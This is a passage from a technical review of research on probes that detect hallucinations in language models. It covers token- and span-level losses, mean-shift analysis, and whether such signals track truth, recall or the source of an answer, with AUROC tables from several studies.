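The token loss compares every token's score with its label. Tokens inside a marked entity count ten times as much as the others, which are far more numerous and have the label 0. The span loss uses only the highest score in each entity. Suppose the probe gives the four tokens of a fabricated entity scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, their token losses add up to 6.3, which pushes the probe to raise all four scores. The span loss is only 0.1, because one high score is enough. For a supported entity, the span loss is low only if every token's score is low. ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, which gradually shifts the training from all the tokens in an entity to the highest-scoring one.

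A second version adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights in the layers before the probe. Training the adapters together with the probe changes the hidden states so that the probe detects fabrications more accurately, but those states no longer show the original model's activity.

For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROCs were:

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
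|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical and maths questions came from datasets that the researchers had not used to train the probes. The maths result is surprising because the probes had learned to detect fabricated entities, not faulty calculations. It suggests that the probes respond partly to a more general sign of error.

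The comparison is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy on long answers. Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before each entity, had the model continue it ten times, and measured how much the continuations differed. A biography can continue in many correct ways, so the continuations may differ even when the model recalls everything. Farquhar and colleagues partly avoided this problem by writing specific questions about each claim.

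The trivia test is also easier than ordinary use because it includes only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. Even there, the linear probe didn't always outperform the entropy of the model's next-token predictions. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.94 for entropy.

On long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. Asking the models whether their own sentences contained hallucinations worked fairly well on trivia, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89, but poorly on long answers, at 0.58 to 0.68.

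A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. At a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities in the 70B model's long factual answers, the linear probe catches 65% of the hallucinated entities and the version with adapters catches 72%.

### Checking the labels

These results depend on labels from another language model, Claude. Obeso and colleagues had a person look up 50 randomly chosen entities without seeing Claude's labels, and the person agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few entities, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to just over 90%.

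They also had a model rewrite 100 Wikipedia passages and plant 904 errors in them, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. The labelling process found 729 of the errors (80.6%). It missed the others because it had not marked any of them for checking. It also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

These two kinds of mistake don't cancel out. Suppose an answer has 100 entities and 20 are wrong. At these rates, the labeling process would find 16 of the wrong ones and also flag about 13 of the 80 correct ones as wrong. If it labeled all 80 correct entities, rightly or wrongly, along with the 16 it found, it would report 29 hallucinations among 96 entities, or 30% instead of 20%. A probe that reproduced the labels perfectly would give the same inflated figure. Obeso and colleagues add that errors planted in Wikipedia text are probably easier to check than those that models make naturally.

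Relabelling 224 answers with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, changed the probes' AUROC by about 0.01, so the choice of labelling model is less of a concern. However, both labelling models come from the same company and may share some mistakes.

### The mean shift

A probe with thousands of weights gives little idea of what it has found. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much of a probe's success comes from one simple difference, the gap between the average hidden state for hallucinated answers and the average for factual ones:

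δ = μ(hallucinated) − μ(factual)

They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with TruthfulQA and two collections of dialogue replies. The datasets supplied both the factual and the hallucinated answers, which the models only read. To score an answer using δ alone, they measured how far its hidden state lay in that direction. They also removed the direction from every hidden state and trained a probe on what was left. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the results were:

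| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the direction δ | 0.834 |
| Everything except δ | 0.499 |
| Everything, without regularisation | 0.928 |
| Everything, with regularisation | 0.952 |

It may seem odd that the rest of the hidden state is useless by itself but raises the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.952 when combined with δ. An invented example with two numbers per hidden state shows how this can happen:

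| Answer | First number | Second number | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, about sport | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hallucinated, about sport | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Factual, about music | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hallucinated, about music | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The averages differ only in the first number, so the direction δ points along it. Scoring answers by the first number alone gives an AUROC of 0.75, because the factual answer about music scores higher than the hallucinated one about sport. The second number reflects only the topic and has an AUROC of 0.5. Subtracting the second number from the first removes the effect of the topic and perfectly separates the factual answers from the hallucinated ones.

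Real probes seem to do something similar. Lee and colleagues tried shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts δ for how the numbers in a hidden state vary together. Its AUROC of 0.920 closed 73% of the gap between δ alone and the best probe.

The drop to 0.499 is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing δ gives the two groups the same average, and a linear probe then minimizes its loss by setting all its weights to zero. The probe would therefore fall to about 0.5 even if the groups still differed in another way, for instance if hallucinated answers were much more spread out. A non-linear classifier could detect such a difference. Lee and colleagues trained a small neural network on the full hidden states, and it matched the linear probe at 0.952, so they found no sign of useful non-linear structure in these datasets.

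For token-level detection, a neural network may work better than a linear probe. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) trained both on long answers from Qwen2.5-7B, with the same kind of entity labels as Obeso and colleagues. They report an AUROC of 0.953 for the neural network and 0.902 for the linear probe. But they list exactly the same figures as accuracy, so one of the two columns may be a mistake.

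### Answers the model reads and answers it writes

Supplying both a factual and a hallucinated answer to each question allows a direct comparison, but it also changes what the experiment measures. Aiersilan used this design on four datasets, and the linear probes had AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000. Methods that sample several answers and measure how much they vary never exceeded 0.541. These methods used only the question, so they gave the factual and hallucinated answers the same score. Their low AUROCs therefore don't show that sampling is a poor way to detect fabrication.

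A signal found this way may not carry over to answers that a model writes. Lee and colleagues ran a small test on TruthfulQA with the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. A probe on supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.943. When they used the direction δ from supplied answers to judge 817 answers that the model had written, the AUROC was 0.477. The δ calculated from the written answers was almost perpendicular to the original, with a cosine similarity of −0.095. (A value of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular.)

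The direction of the mean shift also depends on the dataset, so none of these directions is a general marker of fabrication. The average similarity between datasets was only about 0.12, ignoring sign, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different categories of question. Lee and colleagues think the directions differ because the datasets contain different kinds of hallucination, but they don't rule out that differences in format contribute.

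### What the labels measure

The probes in these studies learned from quite different labels:

| Study | Text the model processed | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | Prepared sentences | Whether the sentence is true |
| Gottesman and Geva | The name of a subject | Share of answers or claims about it that are correct |
| Orgad and colleagues | The model's own answers | Whether the answer matches a reference |
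| Obeso and colleagues | Mostly long answers, written by five different models | Whether a web search supports the entity |
| Lee and colleagues | Prepared answers | Whether the dataset marks the answer as hallucinated |

None of them directly records whether the text came from stored knowledge. The closest is the share of questions about a subject that the model answers correctly, which depends on how much the model knows but doesn't apply to any one statement.

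If the model correctly guesses the birthday of Einstein's landlady and the web search finds no mention of it, the answer is labeled "Insufficient Information", which counts as a hallucination. That happens to fit the strict definition of fabrication. But an obscure fact that the model recalled would get the same label if the search failed to find it.

A probe trained to detect false answers may still respond mainly to missing knowledge, because missing knowledge causes many of those answers. The probe's AUROC can't show whether it does. Suppose 90% of the wrong answers in a test are fabrications and 10% are learned misconceptions. A probe that detects every fabrication but scores misconceptions no differently from correct answers would have an AUROC of 0.95. It would work correctly as a measure of recall, because the model recalls learned misconceptions too. But a probe that detects both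 kinds of falsehood, with a few mistakes on each, could have the same AUROC.

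## Do the signals track truth or only recall?

A probe trained on right and wrong answers might respond to whether an answer is true or to whether the model recalled it. These two possibilities predict different fabrication scores for only two of the four Einstein claims:

| Claim | Score if the signal tracks truth | Score if it tracks recall |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Ulm (recalled, true) | Low | Low |
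| Failed mathematics (recalled, false) | High | Low |
| Landlady's birthday (fabricated, true) | Low | High |
| Landlady's memoir (fabricated, false) | High | High |

Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states show whether a model is recalling stored associations, not whether the result is true. Their evidence comes from false answers that depend on what the model has learned about a subject. These answers are close to the cases in the second row of the table. Cheang and colleagues have no evidence on the third row.

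### Sorting wrong answers

Cheang and colleagues took facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into incomplete sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". They used only four relations (father, mother, spouse and date of birth) because each has a single answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B each completed 12,293 of these sentences, and the researchers marked the completions right or wrong.

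They then sorted the wrong answers using attention knockout. They blocked attention to the person's name and compared the model's next-token probabilities before (P) and after (Q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The sums run over all tokens. With natural logarithms, the result is 0 if the probabilities don't change and ln 2 (about 0.69) if the two sets of probabilities have no overlap. In an invented example with only two possible names, it might come out like this:

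| Person | Before blocking | After blocking | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | Michelle 0.9, Mary 0.1 | Michelle 0.1, Mary 0.9 | 0.37 |
| Unknown | Michelle 0.4, Mary 0.6 | Michelle 0.5, Mary 0.5 | 0.005 |

A large divergence means the prediction depended heavily on the name. Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence over all correct answers as the cut-off. They classed wrong answers above it as associated hallucinations and the rest as unassociated hallucinations.

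| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

The mix of answers depends on how well known the person is. For the least popular of three groups, based on Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the most popular group, the figures were 34% and 14%.

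### Detection and refusal

The hidden states of unassociated hallucinations resemble one another at the last token of the prompt. By layer 25 of Llama, their average cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to how much information about the person reaches the last token. When little does, the hidden state mostly reflects the prompt's wording, which many questions share.

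A separate detector was trained for each kind of hallucination, using 1,000 hallucinations and 1,000 correct answers. The table gives the detectors' AUROCs for Llama, along with those of three simpler measures.

| What the detector uses | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden states at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
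| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every method did much worse on associated hallucinations than on unassociated ones. But popularity, which requires no measurement of the model, reached 0.87 on the unassociated ones, so much of the probe's success could come from recognising obscure people. That would still be useful for measuring recall, since models know less about obscure people, but it is weaker evidence than detecting recall directly.

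Cheang and colleagues also trained the models to refuse. In one version, they paired 1,000 unassociated hallucinations with refusals and left 1,000 correct answers unchanged. Llama then refused 82% of new unassociated cases. When trained on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new associated cases.

The first version also compares associated hallucinations with correct answers more directly. After being trained to refuse questions that led to unassociated hallucinations, Llama refused 28% of those that led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. Whatever it had learned to recognise in unassociated hallucinations was therefore no more common in associated hallucinations than in correct answers. This is what we would expect if the signal tracked recall rather than truth, although the training also made the model refuse many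 questions it could answer.

### Problems with the labels

Because the cut-off is an average, some correct answers must fall below it, possibly about half. A wrong answer with the same score as one of these would count as unassociated, so the cut-off doesn't separate answers that use the subject from answers that don't. Some of the 7,381 unassociated hallucinations may depend on the subject as much as many correct answers do.

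The cut-off also affects the detection scores. Every associated hallucination depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, so a probe could score above chance by treating unusually strong dependence as a sign of error. Suppose half of the correct answers fall below the cut-off, and the other half have the same spread of divergences as the associated hallucinations. Ranking answers by divergence would place each associated hallucination above all of the first half and, on average, above half of the second:

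AUROC = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

A probe could therefore reach 0.69 without detecting anything about truth. The same selection makes unassociated hallucinations easier to detect, because all of them fall below the average for correct answers. A fairer test would compare right and wrong answers with similar divergences.

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels guarantee some of the difference in attention, and they offer other interventions as an independent check. Corrupting the hidden states at the subject also had a large effect on correct answers and associated hallucinations, and a smaller one on unassociated hallucinations. But those states can influence the last token only through attention, so this test nearly repeats the original one. The length of the subject's hidden states is better evidence, because measuring it involves no intervention. In Llama's middle layers,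 these states were about 5% shorter for unassociated hallucinations than for correct answers, and about the same length for associated hallucinations as for correct answers.

Cheang and colleagues' labels also put lucky guesses in the same class as recalled facts, whereas Saynova and colleagues separate exact recall from shortcuts and guesses. Lucky guesses are probably rare in Cheang and colleagues' data, because it is hard to guess a birth date or the name of someone's mother. That makes the labels more accurate, but the study can't show how a probe would score a true statement that the model made up.

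Associated hallucinations may have different causes. Knockout shows that an answer depends on the person's name, but not why. If a model names the wrong father, it may have learned a false statement, confused the father with another relative, or guessed a first name that suits the surname. Only the first is recall of a stored claim. The Obama and Chicago example illustrates the idea well, but the four relations tested did not include place of birth.

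### Evidence in the question and in the answer

A probe's score may also depend on different evidence for different answers. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tested this on 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Cheang and colleagues had used knockout to see whether the model's prediction changed. Luo and colleagues used it to see whether the probe's verdict on a finished answer changed:

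1. They trained a probe to classify answers as factual or hallucinated.
2. They identified the key words in each question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital".
3. They blocked attention to those words from all later tokens, in every layer up to the one that the probe reads.
4. They ran the probe again on the altered hidden states.

A case counted as question-anchored if the verdict changed and answer-anchored if it stayed the same. Blocking random words in the question had much less effect.

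They then removed the question and had the model read only its own answer. The probe's scores changed substantially for question-anchored cases but hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. When a model reads an answer without the question, its hidden states can't contain a trace of whether it originally recalled that answer or made it up. The probe must be using something in the text, or something the model recognises when it reads the text. For example, one of the answers about South Carolina's capital also mentions the South Carolina State House, so a model could check the claim against its stored knowledge without seeing the question.

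Luo and colleagues found that question-anchored answers were more often correct than answer-anchored ones and tended to concern more popular subjects. They conclude that a model's truth signal comes from the question when the model has the relevant knowledge and from the answer when it doesn't. If so, detectors may rely least on traces of recall when fabrication is most likely.

A simpler explanation could account for part of this pattern. Blocking the question may push the probe towards a default verdict of "hallucinated". The verdict would then change only for answers the probe had judged factual. Since the probe is usually right, those answers would be more accurate than the rest and concern better-known subjects. The same default could explain another of their tests, in which they replaced the subject of the question with a different one. That test used only correct answers, so the verdicts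 that stayed the same may have been ones where the probe had already wrongly chosen "hallucinated".

The division does improve detection, however. Luo and colleagues trained one probe on each group and a third classifier to estimate which group an answer belongs to. The combined score is:

p = π × p(question) + (1 − π) × p(answer)

Here π is the estimated probability that the answer is question-anchored. A second method, reweighting, strengthens or weakens attention from the answer to the question according to π, but only while the detector is running. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROCs were:

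| Dataset | Ordinary probe | Two specialised probes | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (popular and obscure subjects) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA (several facts per question) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Combining two ordinary probes instead of specialised ones improved the original scores by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, so most of the gain came from the specialisation. But all of these scores measure how well a method finds wrong answers, so a detector could score higher by making better use of the answer's text while becoming a worse measure of recall.

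### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Unlike Cheang and colleagues, Simhi and colleagues check in *HACK* whether a model could have given the right answer under a different prompt. For example, Llama-3.1-8B consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), measures how confident models are when they make such errors. The researchers selected questions that a model had answered correctly all six times, then added either a message from a child asking for help with a school project or a story about two students taking a test. For each new error, they measured the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy.

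The cut-off for "confident" was the one that best separated correct answers from errors. Even so, 10 to 40% of the errors counted as confident, depending on the model, prompt and measure. Training a model to follow instructions made it more confident in its errors. About 20% of the errors from the base version of Mistral had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the instruction-tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9.

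These errors were not just random noise. For Llama on TriviaQA, about 27% of the questions that produced a confident error under at least one of the two prompts did so under both, compared with 3.6% for random sets of errors of the same size. However, the researchers used only two prompts, and they chose the story about the students because it was likely to cause errors.

*HACK* checks whether the models had the answers they failed to give. Simhi and colleagues shifted the activity of 48 attention heads in the direction associated with correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13 to 21% of errors on questions the model had answered correctly in all six earlier attempts, but only 5 to 7% of errors on questions it had never answered correctly. The difference supports their labels, although most errors remained even on questions the model had shown it could answer.

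They also trained probes to distinguish these errors from correct answers. For Llama, a probe trained on one type of prompt did almost as well on the others (less than 5% difference). So hidden states contain some information about whether an answer is wrong even when the model can answer the question. This qualifies the claim that hidden states mainly reflect recall. However, the probe read the last token of the answer, so it may have used evidence in the answer itself.

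The "Arctic fox" error shows that a measure of recall can't rely only on whether the model can answer the question. The model has the fact stored, but the fact doesn't support what it wrote. A label based only on the ability to answer would count this error as recalled.

### Hidden knowledge

Sometimes hidden states favour a right answer that the model almost never writes. *Inside-Out* defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right one scores higher:

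K = pairs ranked correctly ÷ all pairs

The researchers calculated K with scores from the model's output, such as the probability of writing an answer, and with scores from a probe on its hidden states. If the probe gives a higher K than any of the output scores, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

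| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | About 0 | 0.465 |

With two other wrong answers included, there were eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked three of them correctly (K = 0.375), while the probe ranked all eight correctly (K = 1). The model's preferred answer, BMW, looks like an associated hallucination, because it probably comes from a real link between BMW and the name B58.

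The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters wrote up to 1,000 different answers, and the researchers added the right answer if it was missing. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

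In the Volvo example, the question contains the word "Volvo", so a probe might score answers that repeat it higher without using any stored fact about the bus. Calderon and colleagues suggest another interpretation of the general result, that the right prompt or context might bring out the same knowledge.

The probe was less good at choosing among the answers the models had written. Picking the answer it scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer wherever it was missing from the options, accuracy rose to 32.0%. Finding a right answer among the models' own is therefore still difficult, which fits the low detection scores for associated hallucinations.

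*Inside-Out* also offers a reason why ordinary probes might track recall. It sorts answers by whether the model knows the answer to the question and whether the particular answer is correct:

| | Model knows the answer | Model doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Known and correct | Unknown and correct |
| Wrong | Known and wrong | Unknown and wrong |

Most of a model's correct answers are to questions it knows the answer to, and most of its wrong ones are to questions it doesn't. A probe trained on those answers can therefore separate right from wrong by learning whether the model knows the answer, and may never learn whether a particular answer is right. To avoid this, the researchers trained their probe mostly on questions the model answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one that the model wrote at a high temperature. They describe the problem with ordinary probes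 as a risk and did not test whether it occurs.

A probe trained only on facts the model knows can learn to separate right answers from wrong ones. To measure recall, it also needs examples where the answer is correct but the model doesn't know it. Ordinary training sets contain few of these examples and label them the same way as recalled facts.

### Fabrications that become memories

A model can also learn a statement that it originally made up. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and training makes rewarded texts more likely. The reward often depends only on the final answer, so when the answer is right, training also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning. In their example, a model says Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself and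 then gets the answer right.

The researchers trained six models and extracted false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and measured how often the model chose the false option before and after the training step that rewarded it. On average, the rate rose by 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions the model did not train on. Retracting a statement made almost no difference to how strongly the model memorised it.

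A model that chooses a false option wouldn't necessarily write it unprompted, but the probability of writing the rewarded statements also rose sharply after the training step and remained higher. A sentence can therefore be a fabrication when a model first writes it and partly a memory later. Once the model has learned the sentence, a measure of recall should give it a lower fabrication score, even though its truth hasn't changed.

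### What counts as an error for a measure of recall

A measure of recall should give a low fabrication score to a falsehood the model has learned, such as the story that Einstein failed mathematics. It is therefore not in itself a defect if the measure fails to distinguish true answers from false ones.

Associated hallucinations, such as giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace, are fabrications under the strict definition because the model has stored nothing that supports them. A signal that responds to any use of stored associations would give them a low fabrication score and so overestimate recall, especially for well-known subjects, where these hallucinations are more common. Counting such answers as recalled would remove the overestimate, but the ratio would then measure the share of an answer that draws on associations with its subject, which is a looser idea than recalling a fact.

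Researchers could test this more clearly by training a model on false statements chosen in advance. They would know which falsehoods the model had stored and could compare them with errors it had never seen. As the model learned a false statement, a recall signal should start to score it like a remembered fact, while a truth signal should still score it as false. Researchers could also test correct guesses about facts withheld from training, which only a recall signal should flag as fabricated.

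## Can memory be told apart from the supplied text?

Many assistants answer from documents that a search has added to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A factual statement can then come from the model's weights, from the supplied text, or from neither. Suppose the user who asked about Einstein had pasted in a letter giving the landlady's birthday as 10 September. The reply would be the same word for word, but the date would no longer be a fabrication.

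The company running such an assistant needs to know which source an answer came from. Brink and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer about a nonexistent refund rule for bereavement fares. The airline was held liable. If it had known that the answer didn't come from its policy documents, it could have checked the answer.

Supplied text can also be less reliable than memory. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) gave three models questions with no passage, a correct passage, or a passage rewritten to contain plausible errors. The misleading passages often led the models to give consistently wrong answers, even to questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage. The models' measured uncertainty stayed low on those questions, so confidence doesn't show whether an answer came from memory or from a bad document.

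### Planting a false statement

One way to identify the source of an answer is to give the model a prompt that contradicts its memory. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) recorded a model's own answer to a question, whether or not it was true. They then put a statement contradicting that answer before the same question and noted which answer the model gave.

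| Planted statement | Model's answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Harare is the capital of Florida | Zimbabwe | Memory |
| The Kingdom of Hungary's capital was Connecticut | Connecticut | Prompt |
| Lisa Appignanesi is a citizen of Finland | France (its earlier answer was the UK) | Unclear |

The researchers discarded the unclear cases, some of which may have been fabrications, and trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activity to separate answers drawn from memory from answers drawn from the supplied text. The classifier was up to 87% accurate on kinds of fact it had not been trained on, where guessing would give 50%. At the first token of the prompt, before the contradiction appears, it did no better than guessing.

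The weakness of this design is that the label records which of two competing answers the model gave, so a classifier could succeed by detecting how the model handles a contradiction, for instance whether it rejects an absurd claim. Ordinary documents mostly agree with what a model has stored or add something new, and Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test such cases. They also found that the model tended to answer from memory for subjects that appear more often in a large collection of training text. The classifier may therefore respond partly to how much the model has learned about the subject.

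### AttriWiki

Brink and colleagues avoid contradictions by leaving the model only one source to draw on. Their dataset, AttriWiki, comes from about 20,000 Wikipedia pages, and they build it separately for each model:

1. They pick a name from a passage and test whether the model can supply it in any of three prompt formats.
2. If it can, GPT-4o-mini deletes every mention of the name from the passage, so the model has to remember it.
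3. If it can't, the name stays in the passage and GPT-4o-mini deletes a different one, so that both kinds of passage have something missing.
4. GPT-4o-mini adds an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, and the model completes it.

For example, a researcher might remove every mention of Henry III from a passage about the Battle of Evesham, then end the passage with a prompt for the name of the king of England at the time.

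The main probe learns how much weight to give each layer. It averages the hidden states accordingly and applies the same logistic formula as the probes described earlier. Brink and colleagues report macro-F1, which is the average of a score calculated separately for memory and for prompt examples:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the memory class, a memory example is a hit if the classifier labels it as memory and a miss if it labels it as prompt. A prompt example labeled as memory is a false alarm. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

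| What the classifier uses | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs in the passage | 0.652 | 0.660 | 0.675 |
| Another model's embedding of the passage | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.648 |
| Hidden states, first token of the answer | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| Hidden states, last token of the name | 0.948 | 0.958 | 0.935 |

A small neural network did slightly better, reaching 0.961 for Mistral. The text-only classifiers did better than guessing because the wording of some examples reveals which group they belong to. Phrases such as "born in" are more common in the prompt examples, and words such as "countries" are more common in the memory examples.

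These text-only classifiers are a weak comparison, though, because their input didn't include the answer. A program that checked whether the answer appears in the passage would do very well, since GPT-4o-mini removes the name from every memory example and leaves it in every prompt example. The probe could also score highly by detecting that the model is repeating a name.

AttriWiki also covers only two of four possible situations:

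| | Name in the passage | Name not in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the name | Two sources (not in the training data) | Memory example |
| Model doesn't know the name | Prompt example | No source (not in the training data) |

The bottom right cell represents fabrication. The probe has no category for fabrication, so it classifies a fabricated name as either memory or prompt.

Brink and colleagues also tested the probe on other question sets. On SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, they kept only the questions that a model couldn't answer without the passage. The probe correctly classified 92 to 99.6% of the answers as coming from the prompt. On WebQuestions, which has no passages, it classified 95.5 to 99.6% as coming from memory. Brink and colleagues counted all of these "memory" labels as correct because there was no passage to copy from. But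 models of this size almost certainly get some of the questions wrong, and some of the wrong answers are probably fabrications. The label "memory" therefore seems to mean only that the answer didn't come from the prompt. Such a probe might estimate how much of a reply came from the prompt, but it can't divide the rest into recalled and fabricated parts.

The probe also worked on the planted contradictions, although it hadn't trained on any. Its macro-F1 was 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the probe designed for that task. The first probe did badly on some kinds of fact, especially who owns or makes a product, which AttriWiki hardly covers.

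### Source or familiarity?

Every memory example in AttriWiki involves a name familiar to the model, and every prompt example involves an unfamiliar one. The work on entity recognition found that hidden states carry information about whether a name is familiar, so the probe may partly be detecting familiarity. This is hard to fix in the training data because when a passage contains a familiar name, the answer could come from either memory or the passage, and the example has no clear label.

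Three further tests used SQuAD. In at least two of them, and probably all three, the model could supply the facts without a passage. A probe that measured only how familiar a fact was to the model would classify nearly all of these answers as memory.

| Passage supplied with the question | Answers classified as memory |
|---|---|
| Unrelated passage | 92% |
| Decoy: unrelated passage that contains the answer's exact words | 72% |
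| Original passage, which answers the question | 13% |

The test with unrelated passages shows that the probe doesn't just detect whether a passage is present. The main transfer test couldn't show this, because every SQuAD question had a passage and no WebQuestions question did. But the probe could still be detecting familiarity, since a familiarity detector would also pass the test with unrelated passages.

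The original passages provide much better evidence. The facts were familiar, yet the probe classified only 13% of the answers as memory, so it can't be detecting familiarity alone. The answer's words appear in both the decoy and the original passages, yet the results differ by about 60 percentage points, so it can't be detecting repetition alone either. Repetition does have some effect, and it had a larger effect on the neural network, which was only 54% accurate on the decoys. Brink and colleagues also didn't check that every decoy passage was irrelevant.

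It remains unclear whether the probe detects which source the model used. Brink and colleagues interpret the 13% as showing that models tend to use the passage when they could use either source. But they had no independent record of which source the model used. A probe that detected whether the passage contains the answer would give a similar result, even if the model had answered from memory.

Answers were more likely to be wrong when the probe attributed them to a source that didn't contain the fact. When the model knew the fact and the passage was irrelevant, answers attributed to the prompt were up to about 70% more likely to be wrong than those attributed to memory. For example, if 20% of the answers attributed to memory were wrong, up to about 34% of those attributed to the prompt would be wrong. When the model didn't know the fact and the passage supplied it, answers attributed to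 memory were about 30% more likely to be wrong than those attributed to the prompt. Many answers were still wrong when the probe attributed them to the intended source.

### Separate scores for the prompt and for memory

A probe like AttriWiki's attributes an answer to either the supplied text or the model's memory, but an answer can draw on both. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores each source separately. It treats attention as the route for supplied text and feed-forward networks as the route for stored knowledge.

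The External Context Score measures how closely a new token resembles the parts of the passage that an attention head attends to most. It is the cosine similarity between the new token's final-layer hidden state and the average final-layer hidden state of the 10% of passage tokens that receive the most attention from that head.

The Parametric Knowledge Score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the logit lens predictions just before and just after the network. If the network shifts the leading candidate from "Paris" to "Lyon", the score is high.

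ReDeEP combines the scores from selected layers and heads, then averages the result over the answer:

hallucination score = α × (sum of parametric scores) − β × (sum of context scores)

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones. Feed-forward networks in the later layers had higher parametric scores for hallucinated answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that these hallucinations occur when a model adds too much stored knowledge and uses too little of the passage.

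Part of this result follows from their definition of hallucination, which covers anything the passage contradicts or doesn't support, so a true fact recalled from memory can count as a hallucination. Parametric scores were also lower when the model could have answered correctly without the passage than when it lacked the answer and hallucinated, the opposite of what one would expect if the scores measured recall. The score may rise whenever late layers change the prediction a lot, including when the model is guessing. As noted earlier, feed-forward networks can favour countries in general without favouring the right one.

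The context score has a similar problem, because a token recalled from memory will also resemble a passage that states the same fact. A model can also attend to the right text without using it. In a check on hallucinated answers, the model had attended to the relevant part of the passage 77.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues call the two scores "intuitive proxies" that may not be exact.

### What later work made of the scores

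Later studies have reproduced only part of this pattern. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated both scores in Qwen3-0.6B, using questions about financial reports. Hallucinated answers again had lower context scores, and higher parametric scores in later layers. ReDeEP had also linked hallucination to heads that copy text, but this link didn't appear in Qwen3-0.6B.

The opposite pattern appears in citations. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (*FACTUM*, 2026) had two Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents and cite a document for each statement. Feed-forward activity, measured as the length of the vector that the feed-forward network adds to the hidden state, was higher for correct citations than for incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that the model uses stored knowledge to confirm what it has read.

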